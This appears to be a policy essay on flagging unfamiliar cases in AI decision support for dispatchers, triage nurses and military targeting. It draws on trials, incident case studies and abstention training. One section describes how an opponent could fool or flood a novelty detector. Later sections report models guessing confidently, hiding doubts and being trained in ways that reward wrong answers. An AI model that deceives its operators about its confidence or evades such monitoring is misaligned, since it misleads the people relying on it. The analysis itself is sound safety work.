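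The second group completed fewer photographs, about 24 instead of 25. Multiplying by accuracy gives roughly 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 in the first group. In an emergency department, extra checking would take time from other patients. Rewarding every independent answer often led people in the third group to choose to solve a photograph themselves and then submit the AI's answer anyway. A hospital that required an "independent assessment" of every flagged patient might get the same result.

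### Alerts to emergency dispatchers

Copenhagen's emergency service tested AI alerts on real calls (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). A model analysed the audio of calls and estimated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it.

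The alerts didn't clearly change how many cardiac arrests dispatchers recognised. Dispatchers identified 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't. They took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the model had raised its alert about 20 seconds earlier.

The trial had little chance of finding a large effect on recognition because it included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers recognised nine out of ten of those without help. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a 10-point improvement, but the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. The counts are compatible with an effect on recognition anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. Dispatchers did have room to recognise arrests sooner, but they were no faster with the alerts.

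About 82% of the alerts were false, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool gave no explanation for its predictions. An earlier alert could not save time if dispatchers waited until they had heard enough to be sure. A novelty flag gives the operator less information than these alerts, which at least named a condition with a known response.

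A Swedish trial had a better result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in which several lower-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. In about half of them, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient whom a model rated at highest risk. The ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs taken later, in 68.3% of situations with the mark and 62.5% without it, a barely statistically significant difference. Dispatchers also sent the ambulance sooner after starting the comparison, with a median of 96 seconds with the mark and 202 without it.

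The mark was red when the model was confident and orange when it was less confident, which makes it the closest thing to a novelty flag in these live trials. The model's choice was right in 78.5% of red cases and 67.4% of orange ones, but dispatchers followed it about equally often, in 81.7% and 80.3% of cases. The developers had set the cut-off so that about half of cases would be orange, which is too many for the colour to stand out. Orange also indicated low confidence rather than novelty, and dispatchers had no different procedure to follow when they saw it.

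Paying attention to the colour might not have helped. Spangler and colleagues estimated that always following the model would have been right 72.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for following it on red cases and keeping the dispatchers' decisions on orange ones. The comparison isn't a clean test of the dispatchers' own judgment, because they had seen the model's choice and usually followed it.

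### If the situation is new to the operator too

The most serious objection to a flag is that the operator may be no better than the model in a situation that is new to both. Deferring would then replace the model's poor guess with a hurried and equally poor one from the operator. In the alien puzzles, people working alone under the timer scored 0.51, so deferring to them would have raised the average score only on puzzles where the AI scored lower than that. Without the timer, deferring would have helped wherever the AI scored below 0.66.

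*Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a National Academies report on AI in military command, warns that people who supervise automation can have poor awareness of the situation when they need to intervene, and that their manual skills can decline. It also lists brittleness among AI's weaknesses and concludes that AI can't be left to operate alone in many novel situations. Operators may therefore be most needed in novel situations, even though supervising the AI may have left them less prepared to take over.

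In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein brought together two schools of psychology, one that documents errors of judgment and one that studies skilled decisions in the field. They concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* adds that this learning requires enough experience and timely, reliable feedback. It also notes that Kahneman and Klein considered medicine and firefighting fairly favourable settings for intuition.

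Given these conditions, a flag should help most when the situation is new to the model but not to the operator. A nurse who trained abroad may have treated dozens of patients with a tropical disease that is missing from the model's local training data. The nurse can recognise the disease within seconds, and the flag gives the nurse a reason to trust that judgment over the model's.

If the situation is new to both the AI and the operator, the operator may still be able to reason about it. A dispatcher who has never handled a fire at a battery store probably knows that smoke from burning industrial goods can damage the lungs. But working out what this means for a caller with a sore throat is slower than recognising a familiar pattern, and 30 seconds may not be enough.

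Experience can also mislead. If the research drone flies like the attack aircraft that the watch officer has trained against, the officer's intuition and the model will both wrongly identify it as hostile, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Officers who seldom learn what unidentified aircraft turned out to be have little chance to correct such intuitions.

### Defaults, second opinions and delay

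A flag can still help an operator who knows no more than the model if it triggers a response that is safe whatever the answer is. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes such a design for refuelling ships with hydrogen. The system estimates a leak's rate from ten seconds of sensor readings, forecasts where the gas will spread, and shows the operator how uncertain the forecast is. A separate conventional system shuts everything down if the gas reaches a flammable concentration.

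An operator who distrusts the forecast can ignore it without disabling the protective shutdown. That shutdown is costly and disruptive, though, and the forecast is meant to help operators act early enough to avoid it. If a flag marked a leak as unfamiliar, operators would lose that help but still have the shutdown as a final protection.

In the Copenhagen trial, if dispatchers had treated every alert as a cardiac arrest by default, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full emergency response. Many services might accept about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, and a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens.

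Defaults become less safe when resources are scarce. In the Swedish trial, sending the ambulance to one patient meant that another had to wait. With the sensitive detector described earlier, a hospital that moved every flagged patient to the front of the queue could move as many as 58 in every 1,000, 50 of them because of false flags. This would protect the flagged patients but make those behind them wait longer.

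A second opinion is more selective, and some services already allow for one. Copenhagen's dispatchers can put a caller on hold while they consult a physician. But a colleague with the same training and the same screen may know no more than the operator. The flag should direct the question to someone with different experience, such as a poisons specialist, who can be reached in the time available.

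Delay helps only if useful information will arrive during the wait. Watching a stable patient for ten minutes may show whether the patient is getting worse. But waiting while gas collects in a closed room uses up the time the operator has to prevent a shutdown.

### When no default is safe

The watch officer has no safe default. Holding fire could cost the ship, and firing could destroy a harmless aircraft. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, M the harm from failing to stop a hostile aircraft and F the harm from shooting down a harmless one. Firing has the lower expected harm when

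p > F / (F + M)

If M is four times F, the threshold is 20%, and the 94% on the screen favours firing. A flag means the 94% has no sound basis. If the officer has nothing better, the best remaining estimate is how often unidentified aircraft in that area turn out to be hostile. A rate of 2% is below the threshold and favours holding fire, while a rate of 50%, as there might be in a war, still favours firing. A flag can therefore reverse a decision even when the officer knows nothing more about the aircraft, but only if commanders have estimated the usual rate and weighed the two harms beforehand.

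Near the threshold, neither choice is clearly better, and the officer should look for steps that keep both options open. Two minutes may be enough to repeat the radio warning, change course or ask another ship what it can see, but ten seconds probably isn't. If there is no time for a default or reversible step, a flag only adds doubt and uses up seconds. Commanders would do better to decide in advance not to use the model for that decision, or to set up the watch so that the officer learns of unidentified aircraft sooner.

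### What a flag should say

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested how much an alert can leave out. 114 people watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems, some of which a briefing had mentioned.

One voice assistant announced problems in full, in the order they occurred, with alerts such as "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of speaking time. The other shortened this to "battery low" when the briefing should have made the rest clear, and used the time saved to announce other problems. Full alerts took 2.8 seconds on average and short ones 1.7. People found a correct number after 98% of the full alerts and 95% of the short ones, and found it about half a second sooner after the short ones.

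Overall, people caught 86% of problems with the selective assistant and 78% with the one that gave every alert in full. The gap was widest for problems that arose late in a scene, at about 90% and 47%, because the second assistant had no speaking time left for any of them. Das and colleagues caution that the assistants also differed in which problems they announced and when, so the benefit can't be credited to short wording alone.

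Short alerts worked because listeners could fill in the gaps from the briefing. An operator can't do that for something unfamiliar, so a novelty flag should name the unfamiliar feature in full and leave out what the operator already knows. It should also identify which information still holds, so that the operator doesn't discard all of it, and give the default action. For the three operators, these parts might be:

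| Operator | What is unfamiliar | What still holds | What to do by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Battery fire near caller | Address | Keep on emergency line |
| Triage nurse | Combination of vital signs | Each reading is in range | Ask senior doctor now |
| Watch officer | Radar emissions | Speed, height, course | Follow captain's order for unknown aircraft |

A flag of about a dozen words might take seven or eight seconds to speak at the pace of the drone alerts, about a quarter of the dispatcher's 30. The dispatcher is also listening to a caller, so text would work better. Participants in the drone experiment responded correctly to about three in ten alerts before the voice had finished, so a flag for an operator with only seconds should give the default first. A flag for a planner with half an hour can start with what is unfamiliar.

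As with endorsements, the flag should list something as still valid only if the software has checked it. People must choose the default action before the shift, because a model outside its experience cannot reliably work out which action is safe.

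## How a flag survives a chain of command

The watch officer who reads a novelty flag also decides what to do about it. But in a headquarters, one person usually runs the model, others combine its output with intelligence from other sources, and the commander, who may never see the screen, decides from a briefing. The flag affects that decision only if everyone in between passes it on.

### How a warning gets lost

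Suppose a model examines drone footage of a river crossing and labels six vehicles as missile launchers. It also raises a flag, because the vehicles are under a kind of netting that its training data didn't include. The wording might change like this on its way to the commander:

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Model's output | Missile launchers, 81%. Unfamiliar: netting over vehicles |
| Analyst's summary | Probable missile launchers, under netting |
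| Report combining several sources | Footage and radio traffic indicate missile launchers |
| Commander's briefing | Missile launchers at the crossing |

Everyone here made reasonable cuts. The analyst mentioned the netting but not that it was new to the model. The combined report left out the netting because the radio traffic seemed to settle the matter, although a supply unit might have produced the same traffic. The briefer had one line for the whole crossing.

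If a warning has an 80% chance of surviving each of the three handovers, it has a 51% chance (0.8³) of reaching the commander. Raising the chance to 95% per handover would increase that to 86%.

Combining reports can also make one weak source look like two. Suppose vehicles at such crossings are launchers 2% of the time, and a report of launchers is ten times as likely when they are there as when they aren't. One report raises the probability from 2% to 17%, and a second, independent one raises it to 67%. But if both reports came from the same model output, the probability is still 17%. A commander can't tell these cases apart unless each report includes its source.

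Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating, in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), that bad intelligence officers have always failed to brief the uncertainty in their data. But she said AI makes it easier to feel confident with "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from". Her account explains how warnings disappear, but not how often this happens.

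### Keeping the warning attached

A provenance record is a note that stays with a claim and lists the data behind it, their dates, the model and version, any flag, and who has checked the claim since. It has to be attached to each claim rather than to the whole document, because people copy sentences from one report into another. Software could then mark anything that depends on a flagged claim until a named person clears the flag and gives a reason. The record would also show when two reports depend on the same model output.

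Forwarding every flag to the commander could produce too many warnings. If each briefing rests on 50 familiar claims and the detector wrongly flags 5% of such claims, 92% of briefings will contain at least one false flag. Even with an error rate of 0.5%, 22% will. Staff would therefore have to forward only the flags that matter to the decision, by asking whether the commander would choose differently if the flagged claim were wrong.

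A simpler option is a required field in the standard report form, where the author would have to state whether AI produced any of the findings, what was unfamiliar to it and what people have checked since. Busy authors might type "none" out of habit, so it would help if the software filled in the field from the provenance record and let authors add to the entry but not delete it.

A third safeguard is a rule that nobody acts on a flagged claim until a second source, independent of both the model and its data, confirms it. At the river crossing, a scout's report would count, but another analyst's reading of the same output wouldn't. Because confirmation takes time, commanders also need to decide in advance what to do if none arrives before the deadline.

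### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April (FlightGlobal, 2004). Three people died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The US Army Research Laboratory put the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18%, which matches two of eleven engagements. The other nine were against Iraqi missiles.

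The official US investigation, described in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the Tornado's loss to a failure in the transponder that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. It concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and fired in self-defence. Patriot's only self-defence role was against anti-radiation missiles, so the system presumably classified the Tornado as one.

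The Defense Science Board identified three wider weaknesses. The friend-or-foe equipment worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Communication links were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly forces flew 41,000 sorties while the batteries engaged nine missiles. The board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, so how much each weakness contributed to each loss has to be inferred.

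Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers instead of learning from examples, so the nearest equivalent of novelty is a situation it wasn't designed for. A check on the mix of air traffic would have raised a flag every day, starting with the first. That could have helped a commander decide whether to leave the batteries in a mostly automatic mode, but it wouldn't have singled out the Tornado.

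It is less clear that a flag would have fired on the aircraft itself, because the system had found a category that seemed to fit and a missing transponder reply was not unusual. Even with a flag, the crew might have struggled to reach anyone who could identify the aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would have helped only if they also had better information.

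### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, a US intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which rests on four unnamed people familiar with the events. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

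According to those people, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the report began to circulate in the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

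CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. What prompted the officials to check is not public either. Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the report look reliable, and Keating sees a textbook case of automation bias. Both explanations are plausible, but they are inferences about what readers thought.

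Whether a novelty flag would have fired depends on why the chatbot was wrong. If the manifest contained codes that were rare in the model's training data, its answers might have varied when the analyst repeated the question, and a check on semantic entropy could have detected the variation. If it had given the same wrong answer every time, the check would have missed the error.

The second use of AI is more worrying. The input at that stage was probably ordinary prose about a ship and its cargo, which a detector would have been unlikely to flag. Any flag from the first stage would have vanished unless the software carried it over or the analyst typed it in.

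A provenance record would have shown readers that the identification came from a chatbot, with or without a flag. A second-source rule could have led someone to recheck the underlying intelligence before the aircraft took off. But a rule that applied only to flagged claims would not have helped if the detector had raised no flag, which is a reason to require a second source for any AI finding that could start an armed operation. CNN reported that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

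### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Reports say between 150 and 175 people died, most of them children. The building had been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base but was physically separated from it between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. US military databases still listed it as a military site.

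The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

At least one warning existed years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, describes an analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Those reviews offered little protection if each started from the same wrong record.

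People may have ignored a second set of warnings. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-check outdated intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, a warning reached people who could have acted on it, and better detection alone would not have saved the school.

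Reports disagree about AI's role in the Minab school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg investigation in which officials listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Both accounts could be partly right, since software can correctly process a wrong record and people can then fail to question the result.

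A novelty flag would probably not have fired, because the database described a familiar kind of target, a naval building on a block with other naval buildings. To catch that the description was false, a detector would have needed a newer source to compare it with, such as a public map.

The imagery was reportedly seven years old, so it dated from about 2019, after the school had become separate from the base. A detector that compared the picture with the label might have flagged the combination as unusual, depending on what the picture showed.

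Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software, have made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets.

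These checks suit the error in Minab better than a novelty flag would, because they look for conflicts between sources. But an alert that staff can dismiss when they are busy could still fail, as the earlier ones apparently did, so it matters whether an unresolved flag now blocks a strike.

Maven also can't correct the military's master databases. If an analyst fixes an inconsistency in Maven but nobody fixes the original record, the same mistake can reappear in another target list. According to The Decoder, one of those databases dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Linking the tools would have helped the 2019 warning more than any improvement in the model.

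### When the opponent chooses what is unfamiliar

Enemy forces have reason to make themselves hard to recognise. Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* quotes Matviyuk, a source on Ukrainian drones, as saying that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The article also cites Pentagon figures from 2024, when Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The software has changed since then, but the drop is an example of a military model failing in difficult conditions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that an enemy could also feed a system false sensor data, which a detector might classify as entirely normal.

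An opponent who knows roughly what triggers a flag can also provoke flags. Suppose two officers each need four minutes to resolve a flag, so they can handle 30 an hour. If the opponent sends up cheap drones with odd radar signals and causes 60 flags an hour, the officers will be 30 flags behind after an hour, and the next flag will wait another hour if they take flags in order. The opponent gains if the officers slow down or if they become impatient and start dismissing flags.

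Grouping similar flags would let the officers handle 60 nearly identical drones as one problem, though the enemy could hide a different aircraft among them. A sudden burst of flags may also mean somebody is testing the defences or preparing an attack.

A slower way to deceive a detector is to make unusual activity routine. An air force could fly slightly unusual routes every week until a detector that recalibrates on recent traffic stops flagging them. Keeping a fixed set of older cases for comparison would make this harder, but it would also cause more false alarms when traffic changes for innocent reasons.

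Defenders have few real examples to test any of this on. Combat data are scarce, and deception distorts what there is, according to CSET, the Georgetown centre that published the guide by Probasco and colleagues. If a detector catches all ten examples of new enemy equipment in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). That limit also assumes that the next piece of equipment resembles those ten.

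The outbreak of war also upsets a detector's calibration, much as flu season can in a hospital, because both sides start to behave differently.

### Standards, human review and the cost of delay

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to set reliability and monitoring standards for decision-support systems before it buys them. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover systems that only advise. They propose logs, readable records of a model's reasoning, and a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. CSET recommends formal qualifications for operators in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and an officer in each unit who records mistakes. Novelty flags would fit easily into such a scheme, since the logs could record each flag and what people did about it, and outsiders could audit the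 logs.

Others doubt that people can review targets properly at the present pace. On this view, a flag adds one more item to a review that is already a formality. Defense One (2026) argues that the Minab strike shows targeting moving faster than humans can validate it. Critics raised the same concern at the September hearing that Oliverio covered. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) objects that no rule requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

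Commanders stress the dangers of delay. Harding (2026) reported in *AI at war in Iran* that Cooper said AI lets leaders make the right decisions "faster than the enemy", while humans still make the final choice. A mobile launcher may drive away, or fire and hit people, while an analyst looks for a second source.

The critics reply that speed doesn't guarantee success. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, yet the war was still undecided almost nine months after it began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Faster targeting hasn't clearly made war safer for civilians either. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

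The disagreement is partly about different kinds of target. Let p be the chance that a flagged claim is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the error, H the harm from acting on it and C the cost of waiting. A check is worthwhile when

pqH > C

Suppose one in 100 flagged buildings is really a school or clinic, and a check would reveal this 80% of the time. The check is worthwhile unless the delay would do more than 0.8% as much harm as hitting a school or clinic. Delaying a strike on a launcher that is about to fire could easily do more harm than that. Delaying a strike on a building usually won't, unless the people or weapons inside are about to leave.

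The school in Minab was a fixed building, so the case for speed was weak. Human review of such targets may also be more practical than critics suggest. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours. About 63 people could do that in one eight-hour shift, or three people could do it in a month before the war. But the work needs trained staff, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he could already barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017.

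Commanders could require a second source for every flagged building but set a different rule for incoming missiles, because a crew may have no time to find a second source. For missiles, a warning is more useful if it reaches the commander days earlier, while there is still time to change how much the battery does automatically.

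## How a model can be trained to raise the flag

Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to warn a commander that a case is unfamiliar, because "unfamiliar" is never the correct answer in the triage tool's records. Developers have to add that training. They can show the model examples of strange inputs, teach it when a person would do better, or reward it for abstaining or for stating its confidence accurately.

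### Showing the model outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2018 for models that choose between fixed labels. The developer collects a second set of examples that fit none of the labels and trains the model on both sets at once. For a familiar case, training pushes up the probability of the correct label. For an outlier, it pushes the probabilities of all the labels towards equality. The quantity to minimise is

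L = −log p(correct label) − λ × (average of log p over all labels)

where the first part comes from familiar cases, the second part comes from outliers, and λ sets how much the outliers count.

With three labels, the average of −log p is smallest, at 1.10, when each label has a probability of one third. For the research drone, which the model labelled "hostile" with 94% probability, the average is 2.40. If the outliers included enough objects like the drone, training would lower that 94% towards 33%, and a simple threshold on the top probability would then flag the drone.

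Hendrycks and colleagues found that the method also improved detection of kinds of outlier that weren't in the second set. The range of outliers it helps detect depends on which second set is used.

Photographs of objects that an image classifier wasn't trained on are easier to collect than records of patients with diseases that a triage tool wasn't trained on. If a developer made up patients with random readings instead, the tool would mostly learn to reject combinations of readings that no real patient would have. Outliers that look nearly normal would help most, but developers are least likely to have them.

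### Learning when a person would do better

Learning to defer, named in a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, trains a model on the correct answers together with records of what people decided. Unlike outlier exposure, it therefore takes into account who will handle the flagged case.

In the older approach, the model abstained whenever its top probability fell below a fixed threshold. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, cites an analysis showing that such thresholds are enough only under restrictive conditions. A confidence threshold doesn't account for whether the person would do any better.

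Mozannar and Sontag proposed a simple way to include the person in 2020. They treat "defer" as one more label, with its own probability, and train the model to minimise

L = −log q(correct label) − m × log q(defer)

where m is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. Suppose that, for patients of a certain kind, label k is correct with probability pₖ and nurses are right with probability h. With enough data, the model's outputs approach

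q(k) = pₖ / (1 + h) and q(defer) = h / (1 + h)

"Defer" therefore gets the highest probability exactly when h is larger than the largest pₖ. If the best label has a 70% chance of being right and nurses are right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.39 for the label and 0.44 for deferring, so the model defers. If nurses are right only 55% of the time, the outputs are 0.45 for the label and 0.35 for deferring, so the model answers, even though its own chance of being right is still 70%.

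This is close to what an emergency department wants, but the training data are hard to collect. The nurses' decisions have to involve the same kinds of patient and the same deadlines as the model will meet in use, since people do worse in a hurry. They should also come from nurses who had just received a deferral, because clinicians may decide differently after one than they do without AI. Only 10 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed modelled uncertainty about the human partner. No records exist of how well nurses handle an event that has never happened.

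### The price of a wrong answer

A developer can also teach abstention with a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is larger than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

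At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so "I don't know" is better. An answer with a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.5 and is worth giving. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses only 1 point, and the 80% answer has an expected score of 0.6.

To train with this rule by reinforcement learning, the developer has the model answer many questions whose answers are known, scores each response, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests writing the threshold and the penalty into each question. If a model learned to follow such an instruction, a hospital might use the same model with t set at 0.5 for summarising old notes and 0.95 for drug doses.

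Giving "I don't know" a score of 0 assumes that nothing good or bad follows from it. In an emergency, the operator has to decide when the model abstains, and will be right with some probability h. If "I don't know" gets the operator's average score, h − (1 − h) × t / (1 − t), answering is better when p > h, whatever the value of t. This is the rule for learning to defer. A high penalty for wrong answers makes sense when abstaining leads to a safe default, such as keeping a caller on the emergency line, but it makes the model abstain too often when abstaining only leaves a hurried person to make the same guess.

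### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models set t at 0, so a wrong answer loses no points. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam in which a blank answer earns no points. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to pick the version that guesses more.

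Guessing is most harmful on rare facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved a lower limit on a model's error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, its error rate on these facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training text. Later stages can reduce these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but abstaining lowers its accuracy score.

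They showed the effect by testing four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a check. In the version with the check, the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. They scored both versions on plain accuracy, then repeated the test with a rule in the question that amounted to a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer.

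| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Penalty score, no check | Penalty score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model but lowered every accuracy score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have removed it. With the penalty, the check raised all four scores.

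When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models without the check scored below zero, even though the penalty was in their instructions. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Human ratings can have the same effect. Many developers train language models on people's judgments of which response is better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings learn that preference.

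### Rewarding accurate confidence

"I don't know" is all or nothing, while a stated probability lets the operator, or a threshold set by the hospital, decide what to do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities.

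If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. For an answer with an 80% chance, stating 80% gives an average reward of 0.64, stating 100% gives 0.60, and stating 50% gives 0.55. When q = p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score, another common scoring rule for probabilities, lacks this second property. It sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. Suppose the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right. Under a logarithmic version of the reward, giving that answer with a stated confidence of 30% would earn −0.31 on average, while giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, would earn 0. Training could therefore teach the model to give wrong answers to hard questions on purpose.

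The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, the new reward barely changed accuracy (62.1%, down from 63.0%), but it cut the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.37 to 0.03.

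### How current models behave

Much of the recent progress in language models comes from training them to reason at length before answering, with rewards for correct final answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects abstention. Its 20 question sets include many questions that cannot be properly answered because they lack information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most with answerable questions.

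The models' reasoning often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer. Letting one model reason at greater length made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and it abstained less on one set of mathematical problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that the internal workings of reasoning models reflected whether a problem had a solution, but the models still failed to abstain.

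Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details about the patient, models almost never abstained when they should have. Telling the models when to abstain helped and added few needless abstentions, so a hospital can improve how well a model abstains without retraining it.

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones differ widely. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. The test also measures what the firm calls the hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses instead of abstaining on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

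| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, the first model answers 59% wrongly, or 236, and abstains on 164, so 28% of all its answers are wrong. The second answers only 4% wrongly, or 16, and abstains on 384, so less than 3% of its answers are wrong. An officer could rely on the second model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but not on the first.

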